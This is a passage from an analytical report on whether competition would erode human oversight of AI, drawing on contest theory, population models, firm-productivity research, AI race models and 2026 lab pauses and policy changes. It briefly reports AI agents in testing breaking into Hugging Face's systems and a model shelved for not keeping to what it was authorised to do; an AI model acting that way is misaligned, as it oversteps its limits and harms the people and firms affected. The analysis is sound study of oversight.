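That is only true if losing one battle doesn't affect the odds in the next. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a model in which each player stakes a fraction of its resources and the winner takes the loser's stake. Suppose one side has 90 units, the other has 100, and each stakes a fifth. At a decisiveness of 1, the weaker side wins 47% of the time. If it wins, it leads 110 to 80 and has a 58% chance of winning the next round. If it loses, it trails 72 to 118 and has a 38% chance.

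The weaker side wins less often, but it gains 20 units when it wins and loses only 18 when it doesn't. At a decisiveness of exactly 1, its average gain is therefore zero, and its chance of eventually holding nearly everything stays at 47% however many rounds the two sides fight. Below 1, it gains on average. At a decisiveness of 10, it loses about 8 of its 90 units in an average first round. So when winners keep what they take and both sides stake the same fraction, a small penalty grows over repeated rounds only if decisiveness is above 1.

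Actors who specialise in winning contests also need large enough stakes to survive. de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues simulate 10,000 players on a grid, who cooperate, exploit cooperators or fight. Fighters only redistribute wealth that others produce. When players stake too little of their wealth on fights, and exploiting cooperators isn't too profitable, fighters die out and everyone cooperates.

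Tullock's formula also assumes that only the ratio of strengths counts, so that 90 against 100 is the same as 900 against 1,000. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the difference counts:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(*k* × (rival's strength − own strength)))

With *k* = 0.04, the value he uses in his examples, a side with 90 units against 100 wins 40% of the time, and a side with 900 against 1,000 wins less than 2% of the time. Under this formula, a 10% penalty that is a minor disadvantage in a battle between small forces could be decisive in a war between large ones.

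Hirshleifer argues that the difference form better matches one feature of military experience, that an army gains most from extra forces when they take it from slightly weaker than its enemy to slightly stronger. A modest oversight penalty would therefore matter most when the two sides are nearly equal. He expects the ratio form to apply on a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor, or the winner gets tired and distracted.

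The two formulas also give different results for a side that gives up. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference form, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it less does best by not fighting, and it still gets 6.7% of the prize. A side can be defeated without being eliminated, and the argument for catastrophe requires something close to elimination.

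A defender's advantage can also offset a penalty. Jia and Skaperdas describe an extended formula that gives one side an advantage even when strengths are equal. At a decisiveness of 1, an overseen defender with 90% of its attacker's strength has an even chance of winning if it would win 53% of the time at equal strength. That figure rises to 74% at a decisiveness of 10 and to more than 99% at 50. Other versions of the formula allow for a draw, in which both sides survive.

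Very few researchers have estimated how decisive real battles are. Jia and Skaperdas report an analysis by Rotte and Schmidt of a database of battles since 1600. Around the average ratio of about 2.2 attackers to each defender, one more attacker per defender adds roughly five percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. That would fit a decisiveness of about 0.5, or one of about 4 or 5, though the higher values would mean that attackers who outnumbered their enemies two to one nearly always won. With any of these values, a side with 90% of its rival's strength would win between 37% and 49% of battles.

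This is a rough inference about troop numbers. In the same analysis, better leadership raises the attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points and better intelligence by about 26, while better technology has no detectable effect. If human control makes command slower or worse, it could therefore reduce the chance of winning far more than a 10% shortage of soldiers would. But the historians who rated leadership knew who had won, which may have influenced their ratings, although Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias is not severe. Also, most engagements in the database lasted a day or less, and people commanded all of them.

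### How luck protects the weaker side

The growth formula describes large groups, in which good and bad luck roughly cancel out. A handful of states or AI developers may be too few for that. Biologists study small populations with the Moran process, which *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* (Hindersin and Traulsen, 2014) describes. At each step, one individual reproduces, chosen with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces another individual chosen at random. For firms or states, replacement could mean that one actor takes over another, or that the second copies the first.

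Suppose one of *N* actors drops oversight and becomes *r* times as fit as each of the rest. However many unoverseen actors there are at a given moment, the next change is *r* times as likely to add one as to remove one. The process ends when all the actors are of the same kind. Starting from *i* unoverseen actors, the chance that they take over is

(1 − 1/*r*^*i*) / (1 − 1/*r*^*N*)

If six actors are equally fit, a single unoverseen actor has a one-in-six chance, about 17%, of being the one everyone ends up following. A 10% fitness advantage raises that to 21%. If five of the six have already dropped oversight and have the same 10% advantage, the actor that kept it still has a 13% chance of being the one everyone follows. A single unoverseen actor would need to be about twice as fit as the others to have an even chance of taking over.

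A larger population gives selection more influence. Among 100 actors, a lone newcomer with no advantage has a 1% chance of taking over, while one with a 10% advantage has a 9% chance. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) shows that as the population grows, the newcomer's chance tends to 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is its fitness relative to the others. So even in a very large population, a newcomer with a 10% advantage dies out ten times in eleven.

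But if one defector fails, others may try. If each attempt has a 9% chance and a new one starts whenever the last dies out, eight attempts make a takeover more likely than not. So luck strongly protects overseen actors from a single defector, but only weakly if defectors keep coming.

Starting numbers matter more than either of these. If half the actors are unoverseen at the start, the formula gives them odds of taking over equal to *r* raised to the number of unoverseen actors. With a 10% advantage, they take over 57% of the time when there are three actors on each side and 99% of the time when there are fifty.

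In the process described so far, any actor can replace any other. Hindersin and Traulsen also study networks in which actors can replace only their neighbours. If every actor has the same number of neighbours, the chance of a takeover doesn't change. On some uneven networks, such as a star, where all the others connect only to a central actor, a newcomer with an advantage is more likely to take over, but the takeover may take much longer. With four actors and no difference in fitness, a successful takeover takes about 9 steps on average when all are connected and about 23 on a star. We therefore can't infer how soon a penalty would displace overseen actors from the chance that it eventually will.

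### The thresholds side by side

In all of these routes except the firm that runs out of money, the logarithm of the odds changes by the relative advantage times a multiplier. The multiplier is the number of years for growth, the elasticity for prices, and the decisiveness for contests. In a Moran process that starts with equal numbers of each kind, it is the number of actors on each side. To bring a group down from half to 1%, the product has to reach 4.6. An advantage of about 1% is enough when the multiplier is 460 but has almost no effect when it is 1. A claim that oversight carries a 5% or 50% penalty is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the multiplier.

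| Route | Penalty needed | What would break the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Level cost, overseen share falls from half to 1% | A loss of 99% of output at once | The cost recurs with each new product, or comes just before a decisive contest |
| Growth gap, unoverseen share rises from 1% to half | 46% a year to do it in ten years, 4.6% a year to do it in a century | The gap changes with market shares, or unoverseen actors fill a niche and stop |
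| Reinvested profit, margin of 20%, unoverseen share rises from 1% to half | 5% added to costs takes 135 years, and 25% takes 25 years | Outside investors move their money, or owners spend the profit |
| Losses and exit | Added costs of 25% at a margin of 20%, or about 3% at a margin of 3% | The firm can raise its price, or somebody covers its losses |
| Higher prices, overseen firm loses half its sales | A price 41% higher at an elasticity of 2, or 3.5% higher at 20 | Rivals' prices rise too, or customers will pay for oversight |
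| One contest, overseen side's chance of winning falls to 10% | 89% weaker at a decisiveness of 1, 20% weaker at 10, 4% weaker at 50 | Defenders have an advantage, draws are common, or the difference in strength counts instead of the ratio |
| Chance, one unoverseen actor among six has an even chance of taking over | About twice the fitness of each rival | More actors drop oversight, or new ones keep trying |

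## How hard do real markets punish higher costs?

In the thresholds above, a firm loses half its sales when its price is anywhere from 3.5% to 41% above its rival's, depending on how readily customers switch. Jan Leike suspects that AI developers are near the low end. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that companies selling language models start from roughly equal raw models, so customers who care about a particular task will move to whichever rival skimped on alignment and does that task better. He writes that being 10% more expensive "could mean a loss of a lot of customers in the long run". He thinks this applies especially to models that other companies' software calls through an API (application programming interface), because those customers can switch suppliers easily.

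Leike doesn't say how many customers "a lot" is. A firm that charges 10% more loses 17% of its sales at an elasticity of 2, 38% at 5, half at about 7 and 85% at 20. These figures, and later conversions that name no source, are my own calculations. Leike's 10% also refers to extra computing, not price. Computing cost about a fifth of revenue in the translation example, so using 10% more of it would justify a price rise of only 2%. That rise would lose the firm 4% of its sales at an elasticity of 2 and a third at 20.

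Leike's example is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free, for instance, which would have attracted users even if its restrictions had been just as strict.

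Economists have far more data on ordinary firms, and have spent decades asking whether the efficient ones displace the rest.

### How unequal are competing firms?

Firms in the same industry often differ widely in efficiency. In *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of research on productivity, Syverson (2010) compares American factories within narrowly defined industries by total factor productivity, the output a factory gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is above five to one. These gaps would be much smaller if markets quickly eliminated every firm that was 10% less efficient than its rivals.

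So a factory can get barely half as much out of its inputs as a nearby competitor and still stay open. An oversight penalty of 5% or 10% is small by comparison, but a firm that insists on human review pays it every year, while these productivity gaps partly fade. Syverson reports that about 60% to 80% of a factory's productivity advantage or disadvantage remains a year later. At 70%, about half of it is gone after two years. A firm may therefore survive a temporary disadvantage that would put it out of business if it were permanent.

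Syverson also describes the link between productivity and survival as one of the most robust findings in the field, holding in almost any country, period or industry. The inefficient factories in his comparison haven't closed yet, but some will. The argument about AI depends more on how fast such closures happen than on whether they happen.

### Do the more efficient firms grow?

In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) looked for evidence that efficient firms either undercut their rivals or earn higher profits and invest them in growth, as most theories of competition assume. They used records of manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004, and compared firms only within narrow industries such as footwear or machine tools. They measured productivity as value added per employee, where value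 added is roughly sales minus the cost of materials and services.

The more productive firms were clearly more profitable, but they hardly grew faster. Bottazzi and colleagues found that productivity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in sales growth in most industries, and profitability for about 5%. Firms mostly didn't use their extra profit to expand, which weakens the case for displacement through reinvestment. Even when firms reinvested every dollar of profit, displacement from a 5% cost increase took 135 years.

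Their results are more mixed than this summary suggests. In many of the industries, when a firm's profit margin was four percentage points below its own average, its sales growth that year was two to five points lower. The reinvestment calculation predicted a four-point loss for the same drop in margin. But a poor year for sales also lowers the margin, so the causation could run the other way. When they compared firms with each other in a single year, the relationship between profit and growth was close to flat.

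Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, extended the work to 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. They first split each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside firms and the movement of workers from less to more productive firms. In the median industry, this movement contributed 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The United States and Britain have a reputation for freer markets, but the contribution was smaller in both than in France.

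They then tested how well productivity predicts a firm's sales growth. It accounted for 14% to 19% of the variation, depending on the country, and nearly all of that came from changes in a firm's productivity relative to its rivals. Being permanently more or less productive made almost no difference to growth. In a typical industry, the coefficient was about 0.2 on this year's productivity and about −0.2 on last year's. If oversight made a firm permanently 10% less productive, those coefficients imply that its sales would grow about two percentage points less in the first year and at the normal rate afterwards. A firm that started with the same sales as an otherwise equal rival would suffer a small, one-time loss of share, from 50% of their joint sales to about 49.5%.

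Selection can be strong even when the share of explained variation is low, because luck largely cancels out across thousands of firms. In the long run, the size of the effect matters more than how much of the variation it explains.

*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) gives figures from which we can estimate how much lower productivity slows a firm's growth. Its data come from a survey that followed a representative sample of independent American businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Labour productivity accounted for about 20% of the variation in growth, again almost entirely through changes in productivity rather than its level, and profitability accounted for 1.4%. In the simplest model, the level of productivity does have a slight effect. Taken at face value, it means that a firm 10% less productive than its rivals grows about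 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly. With that growth gap, the more productive firms would need about 1,500 years to go from 1% of a market to half, or about 700 years at the top of the estimate's margin of error. The effect disappears when the model compares each firm with its own past.

Less productive firms also lose ground by failing more often, and here the level of productivity does matter. In an average year, 9.1% of firms in the least productive fifth closed for good, against 4.3% in the most productive fifth. If two groups differed only in this way, the better one would need nearly 90 years to go from 1% of the market to half. But the productivity gap between those fifths is probably much larger than 10%. In the statistical model, being 10% less productive raises a firm's yearly chance of failure from about 6.5% to 6.6%. Adding this to the slower growth shortens the 1,500 years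 to about 1,100.

Productivity accounted for only 6% of the variation in which firms failed. State, industry and year together accounted for about 40%, and the owner's characteristics, such as experience and education, for about 11%. Nearly 29% of the firms that closed were in the top 40% for productivity at the time.

These conversions are rough, and they probably make selection look too slow. Surveys measure productivity with random error, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. Value added per employee also isn't the same as cost. A firm with few machines and low wages may have unproductive workers and still sell at a competitive price, although Dosi, Moschella and colleagues got similar results with total factor productivity. But they also point out that some of the apparent effect of productivity probably comes from growth itself, or from things like research spending that raise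 both, which would make selection look too fast. Even if the true effect were ten times as large as estimated, a 10% disadvantage would take about a century to displace a typical firm.

The link between a firm's productivity and its growth may also have weakened over time. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that American businesses have become less likely to hire when their productivity rises and to shed workers when it falls. Productivity differences between firms grew over the same decades, so the change wasn't due to a lack of more productive firms for workers to move to.

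### What keeps the costlier firm in business?

Firms in the same industry often don't compete for the same customers. Dosi and colleagues give the example of cars. Buyers don't choose between a small Fiat, a mid-sized Audi and a Ferrari on price, so comparing their makers' productivity does little to predict which will gain customers. Within each segment, though, a firm that becomes more efficient may well take customers from its direct rivals. This could partly explain why changes in productivity predict growth when levels don't.

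The paper on new American firms cites a study by Cantner and others of compact cars in Germany, which scored each model on its price and four product characteristics. At that level of detail, the better models gained market share as the replicator equation predicts. The broader studies may therefore find weak selection because they average over many small markets, some of them fiercely competitive.

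Firms also have more familiar protections. A shop keeps customers because it is nearby, a brand because people trust it, and an accounting software supplier because switching would disrupt the whole office. Many owners are also content with a business of a certain size. Market shares also tend to change more slowly where entering the market requires a large investment that can't be recovered.

AI services have some of these protections, but location hardly matters, since a customer can send a question to a data centre on another continent. Models look like close substitutes when software calls them through an API, because the buyer can send the same thousand questions to several models, compare the answers and the bills, and switch. It is harder to replace a chatbot that holds two years of somebody's conversations, or one that a company has connected to its files and approved after a long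 security review. The models also have different strengths, and a bank that needs a supplier it can hold responsible may not treat the cheapest model as a substitute.

Patient investors may be the most important protection. Among the new American firms, Dosi and colleagues found that productivity accounted for about 11% of the variation in growth in high-tech industries, compared with 20% elsewhere, although their sample included only 152 high-tech firms. They suggest that credit may keep innovative firms alive until their products are ready. AI developers have had access to a great deal of patient funding. OpenAI's latest fundraising target is at least $30 billion, according to Reuters (2026), *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. A developer with that backing can absorb a cost that would close a low-margin manufacturer within a few years.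 But if investors came to see oversight as a lasting handicap, they could withdraw their money much faster than customers leave.

### What does a delay cost an AI developer?

Caution often hurts AI developers by delaying a release. Leike notes that every day of delay loses money if customers would have paid for the unaligned model, even when the developer has no competitors. When it does have competitors, the delay also means selling an older model against newer ones.

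Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to convert delays into lost capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year; its more recent estimate, from September 2026, is 14. A developer that made no progress for two weeks would fall behind by a little under 0.6 points. That is about 3% of the 17 points by which the best score rose between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two-year delay that Yudkowsky expected for a careful project would put it 28 to 30 points behind. A model that far behind Astra would score below OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024.

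The index doesn't measure how many customers a one-point difference gains or loses. Somebody who wants an email rewritten may not notice a lag of 0.6 points, but the same lag may matter a lot to a software company if it determines whether an agent finishes a job.

Several developers slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

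Neither company suffered any obvious commercial damage. The Business Times put OpenAI's yearly revenue, extrapolated from recent sales, at more than $40 billion in mid-August. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was approaching $70 billion by 29 September. That figure comes from unnamed sources, and a rise of that size in six weeks is hard to believe without confirmation. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, but that was a month before the company announced its pause, so the figure can't show the pause's effect.

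The ranking of models changed more visibly than the revenue. On 7 September, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place, with 53 points each, on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, two newer Anthropic models led with 58 and 56. Anthropic took the lead within weeks of announcing its own pause, although much of the work on those models may have been finished beforehand. If customers always followed the best model, OpenAI would have been losing business in September. The reported revenue tentatively suggests that it was gaining business.

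Many customers also pay for closed models when cheaper ones are available. Companies can download Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and run it on their own computers, but by Xiaomi's account it scores 46.3 on the same index, about 12 points below the leader. For customers who choose closed models, a safety measure that makes the model slightly more expensive is probably less of a reason to leave than one that makes it noticeably worse.

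The pauses don't show, however, that firms lose little by being cautious. They were short and covered only part of each company's work, so even 0.6 points may overstate what OpenAI lost in two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down at around the same time, and Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, whereas an overseen firm in the argument for catastrophe faces rivals that don't slow down at all. Demand was also growing so fast that revenue is a poor guide to market share. If a market grows by 20% and a firm loses a tenth of the customers it would otherwise have had, its revenue still rises by 8%. The companies also chose when to pause and for how long, and they are more likely to have paused when they expected to lose little.

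OpenAI's later decisions could prove a harder test. In late September, it paused training of its most capable models until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. If OpenAI made no progress for six months while its rivals continued at the recent pace, it would fall about seven points behind, more than two-fifths of the distance between GPT-5 and Astra. Many more customers would notice that lag than one of two weeks.

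## Can the fear of losing remove oversight before anyone loses?

A developer that expects to fall seven points behind may decide never to pause. Selection removes overseen actors after they have lost customers, investors or wars, but actors who fear those losses can drop oversight beforehand. If every freight broker in the earlier example expects to lose orders to faster rivals, they may all, in the same month, stop having a person approve prices. No broker closes, and market shares stay the same because nobody has gained an advantage.

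The outcome then depends on the *believed penalty*, the disadvantage that actors expect if they keep oversight and their rivals don't, which may be far from the true penalty. Earlier in this report, a 5% cost took over a century to displace profitable firms, but a board that expects its customers to leave within a year can drop oversight in an afternoon. If the board has overestimated the penalty, the mistake is hard to discover, because once every firm has dropped oversight, no overseen firm remains for comparison.

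### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which falls at random anywhere between 0 and some maximum µ. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score wins, where

score = *c* − *s*

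The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. That point equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if µ is 1, and a tenth of the gap if µ is 10.

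Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all the teams choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

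*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If µ is at least *e* × *n*, the teams take full precautions. They start to cut safety once dropping all precautions would gain them more than 1/(*e* × *n*) of the capability gap. That is half the gap for two teams with an enmity of 1, and a fifth of it for five such teams. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, it is the whole gap. Teams with no enmity take full precautions however much speed they could gain by cutting them. (These conversions, and the other figures here that name no source, are own arithmetic.)

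With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team gains from this, because each would also have won half the time if both had taken full precautions. If µ is really 2, the teams have no reason to cut safety, but they still choose 0.5, with the same risk of disaster, if both believe µ is 1.

What the teams know about each other also matters. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but how safely it does so depends on its lead. To overtake it, the second team would have to accept a safety level lower than the leader's by the size of that lead. This stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a team with an enmity of 1 takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the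 weak ones take the most risk. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they have such knowledge. More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. A weak and reckless team is then less likely to win against many rivals. At a µ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

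These results depend most on the assumption that the race happens once and has a single winner. That resembles Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the first project gains a decisive advantage. In a market where the runner-up keeps selling, a developer loses less by coming second, and therefore risks less by being cautious. Another assumption is that developers can increase safety only by going slower.

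### Splitting a budget between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy both. Each developer buys computing power at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more computing. θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about 1% unless the developer spends more on it. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax.

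A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1. A developer's "safety" is its odds of not causing a disaster, so its probability of not causing one is safety / (1 + safety). In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and the probability of a safe outcome is the product of these probabilities. In another version, only the winner can cause one. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and the others receive nothing. If there is one, every developer loses *d*. Every developer pays for its computing either way.

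Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, so their results are not proven for all values. For identical developers, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. (Their introduction reverses this condition, but their derivation supports the version given here.) If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. A developer that doubles its spending on both tasks lowers its odds of safety by 16% if θ is 1.5, and raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5.

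The threshold gives the direction of the effect but not its size. For two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, *A* = 10, *B* = 1, *d* = 1 and θ = 1.5, cutting the price of computing from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster only from about 11% to 13%. The increase is small because the developers respond to the greater danger by raising safety's share of their computing from 40% to 53%. They do this partly because a disaster would harm each of them as much as winning would benefit them. If they lost only the prize in a disaster (*d* = 0), the same price cut would raise the chance of disaster from about 18% to 23%. How far competition erodes safety therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm developers expect to bear.

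Competition is most dangerous in this model when rivals are close. A developer with an overwhelming lead can spend more on safety. But Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a small lead can be worse than none, because the laggard may cut corners to catch up. Developers may also disagree about how hard safety is. Giving the more worried developer cheaper computing reliably helps only if its rival is far less worried and only the winner can cause a disaster. So in this model, a careful company moving slightly ahead doesn't always make the world safer.

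Later work has also qualified the finding that knowledge of capabilities increases risk. Jensen and colleagues cite a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. Economists are still extending these models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Jensen and colleagues alongside new papers on how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

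### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required matching safeguards for each level of AI capability and committed the company to pausing development if it didn't have them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its policy because of a loss it expected rather than one it had suffered.

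When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards on its own and at "reasonable costs" to the company. They include filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that it could meet the requirements for more capable models on its own. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The penalty Anthropic believed it faced was therefore low for the safeguards in use and very high for a pause that might last until such security existed.

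Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is more explicit in his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required it to pause or slow down alone. He saw no way to reach the required security within about two years without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something close to a pause. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, believing that the penalty is high can weaken oversight even while the pledge is in force, by biasing the tests that are supposed to trigger it.

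Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, such companies may believe that safety is easy. Convincing them that others would also slow down wouldn't be enough, because they see little reason to slow down themselves.

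He also didn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses later that year are some evidence that companies will slow down alone, at least after a serious incident, though he was writing about commitments made in advance.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it would delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes its lead is significant. This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's safety depends on its lead. Second, if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker, it would delay until it matched them. Anthropic promises a significant effort, but not necessarily a delay, if a single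 competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy just as cheaply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### What Amodei would do alone

Seven months after the policy change, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used that time to work on alignment.

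Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access at once, whatever its rivals did. But Amodei presents slowing down as something developers would do together, which would give them time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His choices imply that he expects the evaluators to hurt Anthropic's competitive position little and slowing down alone to hurt it a great deal.

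That expectation has some basis, since a year's delay would put a developer about 14 points behind on Epoch AI's index, compared with less than one point for a two-week pause.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that holds back a product loses sales but can keep pace in research, which may be why holding back seems easier to promise.

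Governments were less receptive. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei himself supports slowing down, but not if it would let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An agreement between companies would therefore reduce only part of the penalty he fears.

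Amodei's essay also links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees. The letter is weaker evidence of what companies believe, because employees can call for a slower pace without committing their employer to one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (dated November 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If so, it has already accepted a noticeable penalty and stayed at the front. He also describes a benefit that partly offsets this penalty. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,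 objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence, while the safety standard it sets is still far too low.

### Is competition a reason or an excuse?

All of this evidence comes from companies that profit from moving fast. The belief that rivals would overtake them is convenient for companies that want to keep going anyway, and outsiders can't easily check whether it's true.

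Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, take this view of Anthropic's policy change. One points to the fortune Amodei stands to make when the company sells shares to the public. Another argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever its leaders dislike the result. A third says developers told the public that a pause was unrealistic, and so helped create the lack of political support they now cite. Romero notes that some people read even the call to slow down as marketing for the share sale.

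Karnofsky replies that he always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing discussed clauses that would let a company continue if reckless rivals came close. In his post, he agrees that society can't leave safety to the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the company for giving up hard commitments but prefers an open change to a pledge it would have quietly broken later.

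A company that removes oversight may really fear losing to its rivals, may be using them as an excuse, or both, since a sincere belief can also be self-serving. The motive matters less for the argument about catastrophe, since oversight disappears either way, than for what would bring oversight back. Good evidence that oversight puts a company at little disadvantage, or that rivals are also holding back, should reassure a company that is really afraid of losing, but it would do little to change the mind of one that uses its rivals as an excuse.

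Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead could help distinguish the two, because fear of rivals would then no longer be a reason to hurry. But Anthropic is unlikely to have such a lead while companies overtake each other within weeks, as they did in September. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

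## What does alignment cost a model in performance?

Evidence that could reassure a nervous company is easiest to get for the alignment tax, which researchers can measure directly. They test a model, train it to be safer or more obedient, and repeat the tests. The results are usually points on standard tests, or benchmarks. A rough way to convert them into extra computing is to ask how much the model uses per correct answer. If every answer costs the same to produce and accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, each correct answer takes 20% more computing. (Conversions that name no source are own arithmetic.)

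### What InstructGPT lost and got back

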